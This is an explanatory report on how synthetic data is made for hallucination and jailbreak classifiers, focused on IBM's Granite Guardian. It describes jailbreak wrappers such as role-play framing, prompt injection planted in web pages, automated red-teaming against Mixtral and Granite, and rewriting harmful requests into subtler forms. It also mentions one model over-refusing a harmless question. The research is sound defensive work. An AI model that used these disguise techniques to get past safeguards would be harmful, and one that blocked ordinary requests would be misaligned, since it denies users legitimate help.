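# Synthetic training data for hallucination and jailbreak classifiers: how it is made and what it does to accuracy

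## Safety classifiers and their shortage of labelled examples

A safety classifier is a model that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system and returns a label, or a probability, for one defined risk. Some classifiers look for requests that would help a user do harm. Others, called detectors, look for hallucinations, which are statements in a chatbot's answer that are false or that its sources do not support. Developers build these models from examples that people have labelled. Because such examples are scarce and expensive, developers add synthetic ones, for which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) or a fixed rule produces the text, the label or both.

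### What a classifier reads and what it returns

IBM's Granite Guardian models are typical safety classifiers. Given a text and the name of a risk, they answer Yes or No and give a confidence score. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes checking only the user's prompt for jailbreaking (attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training), but checking both prompts and responses for violence or profanity. To detect unsupported claims, the classifier compares the response with the source document.

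A classifier can screen requests before the chatbot answers, or screen the answers themselves, which give it more evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used one classifier of each kind until testing showed that some harmful answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. Human testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, though the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run. To reduce that cost, the team added a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes roughly a tenth of it to the large one. The small classifier's false alarms therefore mostly use extra computing time and need not affect the user.

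After a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse, show a crisis helpline, or hand the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does. Anthropic expected this handover in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter found that the question "What is protein?" triggered the handover the day after release, though it no longer does. Users experience such errors as over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests.

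To train a classifier, developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and continue on pairs of text and label. For each pair the model produces a probability p, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to lower a penalty, commonly

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a positive example (the thing to flag) and 0 for an acceptable one. A confident wrong answer costs the most. Nothing in the formula says why a text is positive, so the model will use whatever separates the two piles. If the positives happen to run longer, length will do. After training, developers choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a text.

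Labelling examples for a safety classifier can take more work than training it. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a Polish safety classifier on 6,885 texts in about two hours, but labelling those texts took more than 1,500 volunteers and over 60,000 ratings.

### Grounding errors, factual errors and jailbreak attempts

"Hallucination" covers two kinds of error. A grounding error is a statement that the source text does not support. For example, a notice says the library opens at nine on weekdays, but the chatbot's summary says it opens at nine every day. A factual error is a false statement about the world, such as the claim that the Danube flows into the Baltic (it flows into the Black Sea).

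Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish reference faithfulness from factual correctness with two rules. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. For example, the reference answer to a question about Australia's capital might be "Canberra", and the chatbot might reply that it is Canberra, which lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne. The first rule flags this answer because the added detail is not in the reference, but the second accepts it because the detail is true. Conversely, a summary that accurately repeats an outdated document can be faithful to its reference but factually wrong.

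A jailbreak attempt is a prompt built to make a model produce content that its training taught it to refuse. In a mild case, someone who wants a page of insults about a neighbour, and expects a refusal, asks for them as the lines of a rude parrot in a play. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) call the wrapping the exploit and the request inside it the payload. People share the exploits that work with almost any payload. Prompt injection is a related problem in which the attacker tries to override a system's instructions, often by planting text in a web page or email that the system will process. Several classifiers cover both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

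### Why human labels run short

Harmful text is rare in ordinary chatbot traffic. When Wróbel's team ran their smaller model on 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to chatbots, it flagged 2.83% of them, and reviewers confirmed 77.65% of the flags. That is 66 harmful prompts, or about one in 45, plus any the model missed. Their training set is 45% harmful only because they first filtered the candidate texts for dangerous topics, and a filter selects the kinds of harm its designers already had in mind. An early Granite Guardian model classed only 409 of 11,000 chatbot responses as unsafe.

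A rule specific to one application may have almost no labelled examples of violations. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) wanted classifiers for two financial tools at JPMorgan Chase, one to catch prompt injection and one to catch off-topic questions. The logs contained hundreds of harmless queries, but all the violations used for training came from a generator.

Hallucinations, by contrast, are common on hard questions. In the 900 answers that Valjakka and colleagues labelled, three small open models hallucinated in 38% to 51% of cases. The bottleneck is checking the answers. Their annotators compared each answer with the reference and went to outside sources when that did not settle a claim. In a long document, it takes more work to establish that a claim is unsupported, because the annotator has to go through the whole text rather than find one supporting passage. Giving annotators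 verified answers and evidence helps a great deal, though someone has to verify the answers first. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who had this material reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 to 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give).

Labels also go out of date. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 and trained a classifier on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Classifiers may now decline at a different rate, because the data predate most systems in use and the study left out attackers who adapt to the classifier. Hallucination labels go out of date for a different reason, because each new chatbot has its own style and makes different mistakes.

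Annotators also disagree. Valjakka's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on whether an answer was factually correct. Finer distinctions produce more disagreement. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers, agreement between experts and reviewers fell from 0.92 on whether an answer was a hallucination to 0.80 on its type. Carelessness explains some of the disagreement, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) attributes part of it to guidelines that do not say how much common sense or outside knowledge may count as support. For example, two careful people can disagree about whether a report that a meeting took place on Christmas Day supports the claim that it was in December. Wróbel and colleagues kept such disagreement in their training labels, so a text that 66% of raters called hateful is labelled y = 0.66.

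### Three kinds of synthetic example

The most direct method is to have a language model write an example of a specified kind, so that the label follows from the instruction and nobody has to search for real mistakes. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, gave a generator a correct reply from a dialogue and a description of an error, such as confusing one entity with another, and asked for a reply containing that error. Developers cannot assume that the generator followed the instruction, or that its errors resemble those a chatbot makes unprompted. Content filters can also block generation. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, wanted short Polish prompts about self-harm for a classifier, but their provider's filter let through only 14 of 200 requests, so they filled in templates by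 rule instead.

A second method keeps natural text and has a model supply the label. Its main weakness is the accuracy of the labels, on which studies disagree. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's labels matched an expert's on 91.1% of 180 answers, a kappa of 0.82, which is about as high as agreement between two people. Valjakka and colleagues found that every automated labeller fell well below human agreement. These results probably conflict less than they appear to, because the human labellers worked differently. The expert in *CrossHallu* saw only the question, the reference answer and the response, whereas Valjakka's annotators could look things up and so accepted true additions that a comparison with the reference would reject. Rewriting the labelling prompt to ask for factual correctness improved agreement for most combinations of labeller and chatbot, which suggests that much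 of the error arose because the original prompt asked the wrong question.

A classifier can label its own training data. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week on its own predictions, using human labels from only the first month. Its miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless queries wrongly flagged. This worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed gradually. They warn that it fails against an entirely new type of attack.

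The remaining method alters existing human text. Some alterations preserve the label. Górski and colleagues add typos, strip Polish accents and swap in look-alike characters, and a threatening message still counts as a threat after these changes. Other alterations are meant to change the label, as when the generator in *Fence* reworks a real customer query until it breaks the rule. These edits can fail, so for *HalluVerse25* (2025), which pairs original sentences with versions edited to contain a hallucination, two native speakers per language had to check whether each edit had introduced one.

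### Measuring a classifier

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a classifier, since it could reach perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid false positives by flagging nothing. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two dedicated safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, produced fewer false positives than general-purpose models did on average, but missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items, respectively.

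Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high. These measures all change with the threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

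Because AUC averages over thresholds that no one would use, many evaluations instead report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. Recall at that rate can be low, but it depends on the test set as much as on the classifier. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's PromptGuard, at its default threshold, caught 22.8% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. At a stricter threshold, with about 1% false positives, it caught 12.8%. Piet and colleagues, also at 1%, found that PromptGuard caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks in their test set.

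### Precision when positives are rare

Let π be the share of positives in the texts that a classifier sees, R its recall and F its false-positive rate. Of all texts, a share πR are positives that it flags, and a share (1 − π)F are acceptable texts that it flags by mistake. Hence

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

A hypothetical classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It classifies 100,000 texts from a balanced test set, then 100,000 from traffic in which one text in 1,000 is positive.

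| | Balanced test set | 1 positive in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 50,000 | 100 |
| Positives flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Acceptable texts flagged | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 97.9% | 4.5% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The classifier is the same in both columns, and so is its AUC, provided that each class contains the same kinds of text in both columns. But in the traffic it gives 21 false alarms for every true one. Even catching all 100 positives would raise precision only to 4.8%. To make half of the flags correct, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to just under 0.1%, about the same as π.

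Published classifiers behave as the formula predicts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a prompt-injection classifier whose F1 exceeds 0.98 on held-out data. They calculate a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack and 0.070 when one in 1,000 is. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested classifiers that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 at an attack rate of 2%. Because F also depends on which acceptable examples are tested, changing only the proportion of hard negatives (acceptable examples that closely resemble attacks) moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none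 of the evaluations varied that share.

The precision a system needs depends on what happens when it flags something. A precision of 5% may be fine for a lightweight first screen that passes flagged items to a better model, but unacceptable for a system that blocks customers. Developers seldom know π exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of π values.

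The choice of test set can reverse a ranking. Wróbel and colleagues released two versions of their smaller Polish classifier that differ only in their threshold for crime. On a benchmark in which 97% of the prompts concern crime, the stricter version looks clearly worse, with an F1 of 0.712 against 0.817. Górski and colleagues point out that flagging every input as "crime", and nothing else, gets a pooled F1 over all categories of 0.910 on their test portion of that benchmark. On the 3,000 random user prompts, the reported percentages work out at 74 correct flags and 36 false alarms for the older version, against 66 correct flags and 19 false alarms for the stricter one.

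## IBM's Granite Guardian: one classifier's human and synthetic data

Granite Guardian is a single model that detects both hallucinations and jailbreak attempts, and IBM has described the human and synthetic data used for each. IBM released the first version, 3.0, on October 21, 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, and published its paper that December. The current version is 4.1, from April 2026. IBM has since released Granite 4.2, but IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* covers only language and speech models.

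IBM has disclosed much less about the data for the newer versions. The model card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, has one sentence on synthetic data, which IBM added to improve "hallucination and jailbreak assessment". IBM's documentation, which still described version 3.3 in May 2026, also lists synthetic data for function-calling hallucinations, in which a model writes a faulty command to a software tool. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video, and the model supplies the video's number as "video_id" when the tool expects "aweme_id". Neither document gives the number of synthetic examples or explains how IBM made them. Both describe the human labels much as the 2024 paper does, which suggests that IBM kept that set. The 2024 paper covers an older version, but it is still the most detailed account available.

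### Human labels

The human-labelled examples began with conversations that Anthropic had collected for training chatbots to avoid harm. Padhi and colleagues kept only the user's opening message from each and had two of IBM's Granite models and Mistral's open model Mixtral write new replies. These replies are machine-written, but they are the ordinary output that such a classifier has to judge. Three human annotators from the company DataForce labelled each of 7,000 pairs of prompt and reply. They marked the prompt and the reply separately as safe or unsafe, and chose a category such as violence, profanity, social bias, jailbreaking or refusal by the AI.

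On prompts, the annotators agreed least about jailbreaking, one of the two risks that IBM's synthetic data was meant to cover, with an agreement score of 0.725. On replies, jailbreaking scored 0.670, and only refusals scored lower. One likely reason is that annotators can see a swear word on the page but have to infer that a user is trying to get round a safeguard.

The team combined the three annotators' votes in two ways. The strict rule labels a prompt unsafe if at least two annotators called it unsafe, while the relaxed rule requires only one. The relaxed rule labels more borderline prompts as unsafe, but it risks training the classifier on one person's mistake.

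### Choosing examples the model was unsure about

For the last batch of human labels, the team let a partly trained Granite Guardian choose what people should look at. This relied on the model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Granite Guardian's answer begins with Yes or No, so the team takes the 20 likeliest first tokens and adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes", in any capitalisation, to get Y. It does the same with "no" to get N. The probability of risk is then

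p = Y / (Y + N).

If the model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes" and 0.38 to "No", for example, p is 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61.

The team ran the model on the unlabelled Anthropic examples and sorted them by the larger of its probabilities for Yes and No, smallest first. A reply at 0.5 for each went to the top of the list. The team reasoned that labels would improve the model more where it was uncertain than where it was already right. They sent 1,000 pairs chosen this way to the annotators.

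The model had classed only 409 replies as harmful, however, so to keep a reasonable balance the team took 400 of them and 600 of the rest. The ranking therefore mattered only for the replies classed as harmless. Annotators saw fewer than 6% of these, all of them replies the model was unsure about. The batch could correct cases where the model had confidently flagged a harmless reply, but a harmful reply that it had confidently classed as harmless would have ranked too low to reach the annotators.

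### Synthetic prompts and replies

Two Mixtral models generated the synthetic prompts. Some were hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look harmful. The team took ten categories of these from XSTest, a public test of whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. The categories include words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and the private lives of fictional characters. The generator's instructions give the example "How do I smash a ball in tennis?", in which only the verb sounds violent. The generator produced five requests at a time for each category.

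For harmful prompts, Padhi and colleagues drew up a three-level taxonomy. The top level consists of privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. These divide into 13 subcategories, most of which divide into narrower topics. For example, misinformation includes material harm, which includes bad medical advice. The generator received one topic at a time, with a description, and wrote five specific, realistic user requests for each. Working through a taxonomy keeps the generator from repeating the few harms it would otherwise produce most often, but a harm missing from the taxonomy gets examples only by accident.

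These requests were openly harmful, so the team had the generator disguise them. The team gave it a plain request with descriptions of one or more rewriting strategies, and asked for a subtler version that sought exactly the same information. In some runs the generator applied each of 24 strategies in turn to the same request, and in others it combined three chosen at random. The harmful label carries over if the rewritten prompt still asks for the same information.

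The team also collected examples of known jailbreak techniques and used automated red-teaming to produce more. A program searched for prompts that succeeded against Mixtral and Granite, which confirmed that they were jailbreaks for those two models, though not necessarily for others. The team then generated more prompts that showed an intent to get round safeguards, whether or not they would have worked. Finally, it labelled a sample of the whole collection for training.

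The category is broad because intent alone is enough for a prompt to count as a jailbreak. IBM's documentation for version 3.3 gives the example of a user who asks the chatbot to play a bad doctor who makes mean comments, and to diagnose a headache. The classifier flags this prompt as a jailbreak, although it could lead to little worse than a rude diagnosis. In Piet and colleagues' terms, the prompt has an exploit but almost no payload. A company that blocked every prompt flagged under this definition would also block some harmless role play.

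Three models then replied to the synthetic prompts. The team gave them the harmful prompts unchanged and the harmless ones in three versions: with a note telling the model to comply, with a note telling it to refuse, and with no note. The tennis question could therefore produce both advice on smashing and a needless refusal, which gives the classifier more varied replies to learn from. The instruction used to generate a prompt determines that prompt's label but not the reply's, because a model may refuse a harmful request. DataForce's annotators labelled about 2,000 of these synthetic pairs, using the same guidelines as for the other data.

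### Wrong answers from question-answering datasets

Many chatbots answer from documents fetched by a search step, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Granite Guardian checks these systems for three faults: the document is irrelevant to the question (context relevance), the document doesn't support the answer (groundedness), or the answer doesn't address the question (answer relevance). DataForce's categories included none of these, so the team had to find its examples elsewhere.

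The synthetic hallucination data started from HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, two public datasets of questions with a relevant passage and a correct answer. Given all three, a generator expanded the answer into a sentence and wrote three items that were wrong in different ways. In the team's example, the passage describes Peggy Seeger as an American folk singer who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to the singer Ewan MacColl, whose real name was James Henry Miller. The question asks for the nationality of Miller's wife, and the answer is "American".

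| Generated item | Content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Miller's wife is American | Acceptable example |
| Incorrect answer | Miller's wife is British | Fails groundedness |
| Irrelevant answer | Miller's wife has lived in Britain for more than 30 years | Fails answer relevance |
| Irrelevant question | What is the name of Peggy Seeger's father? | Fails context relevance |

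The generator's answer, "British", is the conclusion a hasty reader might draw from the sentence about Seeger's home in Britain. It differs from the correct answer by one word, so a classifier cannot tell the two apart by length or topic. The absence of the word "British" from the passage could be a clue, but the passage does mention Britain. To judge the claim properly, the classifier has to establish that Miller is MacColl, that Seeger was his wife and that Seeger is American. The irrelevant answer is useful because the passage supports all of it. It should therefore fail the relevance check but pass the groundedness check, and a classifier that had only learned to recognise bad answers in general would get it wrong.

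However, the generator's instructions ask only for an incorrect answer taken from somewhere in the document, while the team's definition of groundedness also covers invented details and conclusions that go too far. The instructions don't ask for errors such as crediting Seeger with a prize the passage never mentions. The team also trained on MNLI and SNLI, two older collections of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The pairs that leave it open may fill part of the gap, since their second sentences are unsupported claims.

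### Training and scores

Padhi and colleagues trained two classifiers, with about two billion and eight billion parameters, starting from Granite 3.0 models that already followed instructions. Each training example contained the text, a written definition of one risk and the answer Yes or No. Because the definition is part of the input, one model can check for every risk. They gave each risk category equal weight.

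To test for harmful content, they pooled public benchmarks of prompts and replies and compared Granite Guardian with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

| Classifier | AUC | F1 | Recall at 10% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 67.6% | 29.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 50.4% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 66.0% | 23.9% |
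| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 64.8% | 32.0% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 39.9% | 19.1% |

The larger Granite Guardian has the best AUC and F1, but Llama Guard 3 catches more harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what a deployed filter needs. At a rate of 0.1%, no classifier in the comparison catches more than 7.2% of them. ShieldGemma's F1 is low partly because the team ran it with only its policy on dangerous content, while the benchmarks also include hate speech and sexual material.

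The results for individual test sets show a pattern that is not visible in the pooled score. Of the eight test sets for which the team reports an AUC, the larger Granite Guardian ranks first on three: AegisSafetyTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. All three take at least some of their prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, or from a dataset built on it, and IBM's human-labelled prompts came from the same data. Another three test sets use the prompts of XSTest, which the synthetic hard negatives were modelled on, and Granite Guardian leads on none of them. This does not show that the human labels caused the lead, particularly as the team did not account for overlap between the other classifiers' training data and the tests. But if part of the lead comes from training on prompts from the same source as the tests, those prompts are mostly in the human-labelled data.

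For groundedness, the larger model averaged an AUC of 0.854 over nine datasets from the TRUE benchmark. Of the three specialised detectors in the comparison, MiniCheck, with seven billion parameters, scored 0.873, WeCheck 0.850 and a model trained on the Adversarial NLI dataset 0.815. Second place is respectable for a classifier that also covers violence and profanity, although WeCheck nearly equals it with 0.4 billion parameters. Granite Guardian did best, at 0.946, on claims from conversations paired with evidence from Wikipedia. It did worst, at 0.719, on one set of news summaries, where WeCheck reached 0.830. Training on short factual answers may have prepared it better for the conversational claims than for the summaries.

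The team reports only one score for jailbreak detection alone. With the risk definition set to jailbreaking, the model detected every jailbreak prompt in ToxicChat, a set of real queries that users sent to a public demonstration chatbot in March and April 2023. The team gives no false-positive rate for this setting, so the perfect recall means little. The prompts also date from the first months of public jailbreaking, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model detects later techniques.

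### The missing comparison

In IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the team attributes much of Granite Guardian's ability to the quality of its training data, including synthetic data from internal red-teaming. To test the synthetic part of that claim, one would need an ablation:

contribution of synthetic data = score with human and synthetic data − score with human data alone.

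Padhi and colleagues report only the first of these scores. If a version trained on the human labels alone had also reached an AUC of 0.871 on harmful content, the synthetic data would have added nothing to that score, and if it had reached 0.80, the synthetic data would have added 0.071. The published results are compatible with either case, and also with the synthetic data having lowered the score.

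Comparing Granite Guardian with other classifiers cannot fill the gap, because they differ in much more than their data. The underlying model also matters. The two Granite Guard的 models share a data recipe, yet their AUCs on harmful content differ by 0.089, about three times the larger model's lead over Llama Guard 2. The classifier also did worse when the team started from a Granite model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The team suspects that instruction-trained models do better because most have already had safety training. If so, some of Granite Guardian's skill comes from that earlier training rather than from the data described here.

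The groundedness results are no easier to interpret, because models trained with synthetic data scored both above and below the Adversarial NLI model, which learned from sentences that people had written to fool a classifier. MiniCheck and WeCheck beat it, but the smaller Granite Guardian came last, with a score of 0.800.

In the published recipe, nobody labelled a chatbot's natural answers for groundedness. The training examples came from existing datasets and from a generator, yet the detector scored 0.854 on groundedness tests that consist largely of natural model output. Human labels for natural hallucinations are therefore not necessary for that level of performance. It is unknown how much the generated answers contributed, as opposed to MNLI, SNLI and the starting model.

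Later releases add scores but leave the same problem. IBM Research reports balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and acceptable examples that a classifier gets right, so that guessing scores 0.5. For function-calling hallucinations it rose from 0.64 in version 3.1 to 0.74 in version 3.3 and 0.79 in version 4.1. It would be natural to credit the synthetic function-call data that IBM lists for version 3.3. But that version can also reason step by step before answering, and version 4.1 has a new starting model. Over the same three releases, balanced accuracy on groundedness went from 0.71 to 0.76 and stayed there, while F1 on harmful content went from 0.79 to 0.81 and back. (These figures are for the mode without step-by-step reasoning.)

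The closest test to an ablation measures whether version 4.1 can check a reply against a user's written requirements, such as a rule about the last word. IBM compared version 4.1 with the model it was trained from, which was prompted to do the same task but had no Guardian training. On one benchmark, balanced accuracy was 0.569 for the starting model and 0.844 for version 4.1. This comparison cannot separate the effects of the human and synthetic data, because the starting model received neither, and it does not measure hallucination or jailbreak detection. Separating the effects would require a third model trained only on the human data, which is how researchers have studied the mix in other classifiers.

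## Generating hallucinated answers with known labels

IBM's generator received a passage and a correct answer and was instructed to write a wrong answer, so the instruction determined the label. The oldest of the other methods use rules to edit correct text. Others have a language model rewrite a chatbot's answers or write both the evidence and the claim. One leaves natural errors as they are and has a larger model label them. None of these methods guarantees a correct label, and in the samples that people checked, between 5% and 49% of the labels were wrong.

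An invented example illustrates several of these methods. The source passage reads: "The Harbour Museum opened in 1962 in a former rope factory. Its largest exhibit is the lifeboat Marion, which saved 41 people in a storm in 1911. Entry is free on Sundays." A user asks about the largest exhibit, and the correct answer is "The largest exhibit is a lifeboat that saved 41 people in 1911."

### Editing correct text

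FactCC, a 2020 detector for news summaries, was trained on errors generated by rules. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which takes a sentence from a news article as an accurate summary, sometimes after paraphrasing it or adding noise such as a repeated word. To make an inaccurate summary, it negates the sentence or swaps a name, pronoun or number. In the museum answer, it could replace 1911 with the other year in the passage, which gives "a lifeboat that saved 41 people in 1962". The "inaccurate" label is correct only if the change made the sentence false.

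Editing text to introduce an error often fails. Gekhman and colleagues applied several editing methods to a news story about a firetruck that nearly sank into a sinkhole. FactCC's rule changed "firetruck" to "fire engine". The researchers count this as a successful error, though most readers would take the two words to mean the same thing. DocNLI, which also replaces words and names, made four changes to its summary, and only one introduced an error.

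To measure the gain, the team trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on ANLI plus 100,000 FactCC examples. ANLI is a set of human-written adversarial sentence pairs, also used to train one of the detectors in IBM's comparison. Adding the FactCC examples raised AUC from 0.811 to 0.842 on summaries of articles from the same news collection as those examples, but lowered it from 0.850 to 0.813 on summaries of BBC articles. AUC over the whole benchmark rose by only 0.004, so almost everything the model learned from the rule-generated examples was specific to one kind of article.

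In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) used a language model to generate replacement words. They hid up to 40% of the words in a correct summary, or up to 60% in a correct translation, and replaced some others at random. BART, a model that restores damaged text, then filled the gaps without access to the source, so it often had to invent content. A program compared the new sentence with the original by edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) and labelled the changed words as hallucinated and the rest as faithful.

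If "lifeboat" and "1911" are hidden, BART might return "The largest exhibit is a boat that saved 41 people in wartime." The program would mark both "boat" and "wartime", even though a lifeboat is a boat. The advantage over FactCC is that every word has its own label, so a detector can learn to locate the error.

Zhou and colleagues tested their detector on the output of four summarisation and two translation systems, in which people had marked the unsupported words. On summaries, its F1 was 0.55 to 0.66. A simple program that flags any word with no synonym in the source scored only 0.02 to 0.04 less. The gain was much larger for translation, where matching words across languages works badly. On one translation system's output, the detector scored 0.66 and the best simple method scored 0.29. The study compared the detector with untrained rules, but not with a detector trained on human-labelled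 hallucinations.

### Rewriting a chatbot's own answers

Both of those methods start from human-written text or a reference translation, while a deployed detector reads what a chatbot wrote. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from a chatbot's answers. GPT-4 played the chatbot and wrote 2,000 replies based on facts from OpenDialKG, a dialogue dataset. It then rewrote each reply twice, once to make it faithful to the facts and once to add a hallucination. The instructions named no types of error, and each version's label came from the instruction used to produce it.

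The team trained T5-base, a small model with 223 million parameters, on these pairs and tested it on 312 GPT-4 replies that crowd workers had labelled. They measured its performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, trained on the rewrites | 0.762 | 0.20 |
| T5-base, trained on HaluEval | 0.702 | 0.20 |
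| T5-base, trained on FADE | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| SCALE, with no training on this task | 0.687 | 0.22 |
| G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 | 0.608 | 2.79 |

HaluEval and FADE are older synthetic datasets made by inserting errors into human-written replies. The comparison with them is more informative because only the data differ. On BEGIN, a harder test with three classes, the advantage over the best earlier synthetic data was much smaller, 0.473 against 0.459. A synthetic reply for OpenDialKG cost $0.008, and a human label cost $0.20.

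The rewritten errors also look more like the chatbot's own than FADE's do. Adding an unsupported attribute, such as giving a named person a profession, accounted for 54% of the chatbot's hallucinations, 53% of the rewritten ones and 16% of FADE's. Two-thirds of FADE's errors introduced a new person or thing, compared with 5% of the chatbot's.

The labels were poor on one side. When the team checked 100 original replies and their rewrites, 41 of the originals were faithful, as were 51 of the "faithful" rewrites and 5 of the "hallucinated" ones. Nearly half of the examples labelled faithful therefore contained a hallucination. Some arithmetic shows how a detector could learn from them anyway. With equal numbers of both kinds of rewrite, the chance that an example carries the label "faithful" is

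51 / (51 + 5) ≈ 0.91 if the text is faithful, and

49 / (49 + 95) ≈ 0.34 if it contains a hallucination.

A model that reproduced these noisy labels perfectly would still put the two kinds of text on opposite sides of 0.5. An ablation fits this account. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the hallucinated rewrites with the chatbot's original replies, the two chances became 0.55 and 0.45. That left the model almost nothing to learn, and macro-F1 fell to 0.509. When they instead replaced the faithful rewrites with the originals, the chances were 0.89 and 0.38, and macro-F1 fell only to 0.683. Most of the benefit came from the hallucinated rewrites, whose labels were nearly all correct.

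### Prescribing the error and matching the style

Zhang's method did not specify which error to generate, so developers who worry about a particular mistake might not get examples of it. Xie and colleagues gave their generator descriptions of the errors they wanted. For task-oriented dialogues, they described three patterns (an inconsistent entity, irrelevant content and a nonsensical reply) and added one example of each.

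They also tried to stop detectors from recognising generated text by its style. A language model read the correct replies in batches, listed features such as tone and length, and merged the lists into one short list that the generator had to follow. The generator wrote three candidates for each pattern. A second prompt scored them from 1 to 10, with higher scores for replies that were both more hallucinated and more plausible, and the best candidate went into the dataset. The procedure produced 3,000 hallucinated replies from 1,000 correct ones.

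For the museum question, an answer with an inconsistent entity might be "The largest exhibit is a lighthouse lamp that guided 41 people ashore in 1911", which is about as long and as plain as the correct answer. An answer with irrelevant content might be "Entry to the museum is free on Sundays". The passage supports this second answer, so the label "hallucinated" here covers more than grounding errors. Granite Guardian would classify the answer as a failure of answer relevance.

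Xie and colleagues report that their trained detectors beat prompted language models "by a large margin of 32%". That margin is the difference in F1 points between the trained detectors' average of 0.938 and the prompted models' 0.613, a relative gain of 53%. But the test hallucinations came from the same generators and instructions as the training data. The trained detectors had learned from thousands of such examples, while the prompted models were given at most a few. The test contained no natural hallucinations, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on them.

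The tests across generators and tasks are more demanding. Detectors scored 0.846 on hallucinations from generators they had not trained on. Mixing data from several generators, while keeping the total size constant, raised this to 0.878 and made the scores less variable, but slightly lowered performance on the original generator's text. Detectors trained on one generator scored 0.867 on a different dialogue dataset, and mixing generators did not help there.

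The evidence for style matching is less clear. Removing it lowered the score on a different dialogue dataset to 0.824 but raised the score on unfamiliar generators from 0.846 to 0.867. The error patterns mattered more. On the full method's test data for OpenDialKG, a detector trained with the full method scored 0.920, compared with 0.911 for one trained without style matching and 0.852 for one trained without the error patterns.

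Choosing the patterns by hand can reduce accuracy on any pattern left off the list. When the team removed the inconsistent-entity examples from the OpenDialKG training data and tested on that pattern alone, F1 fell from 0.858 to 0.451. Removing the nonsensical replies made no difference, presumably because they are easy to spot without training examples. With data from several generators, the score on the missing entity errors was 0.762, so using varied generators recovered much of the loss.

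### Building the claim and the evidence together

All the methods so far change the answer and leave the source alone, so a detector can look for signs of editing in the answer without using the source. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) also changes the source. The same claim then appears with one document that supports it and another that does not, so its wording alone does not show which label is correct.

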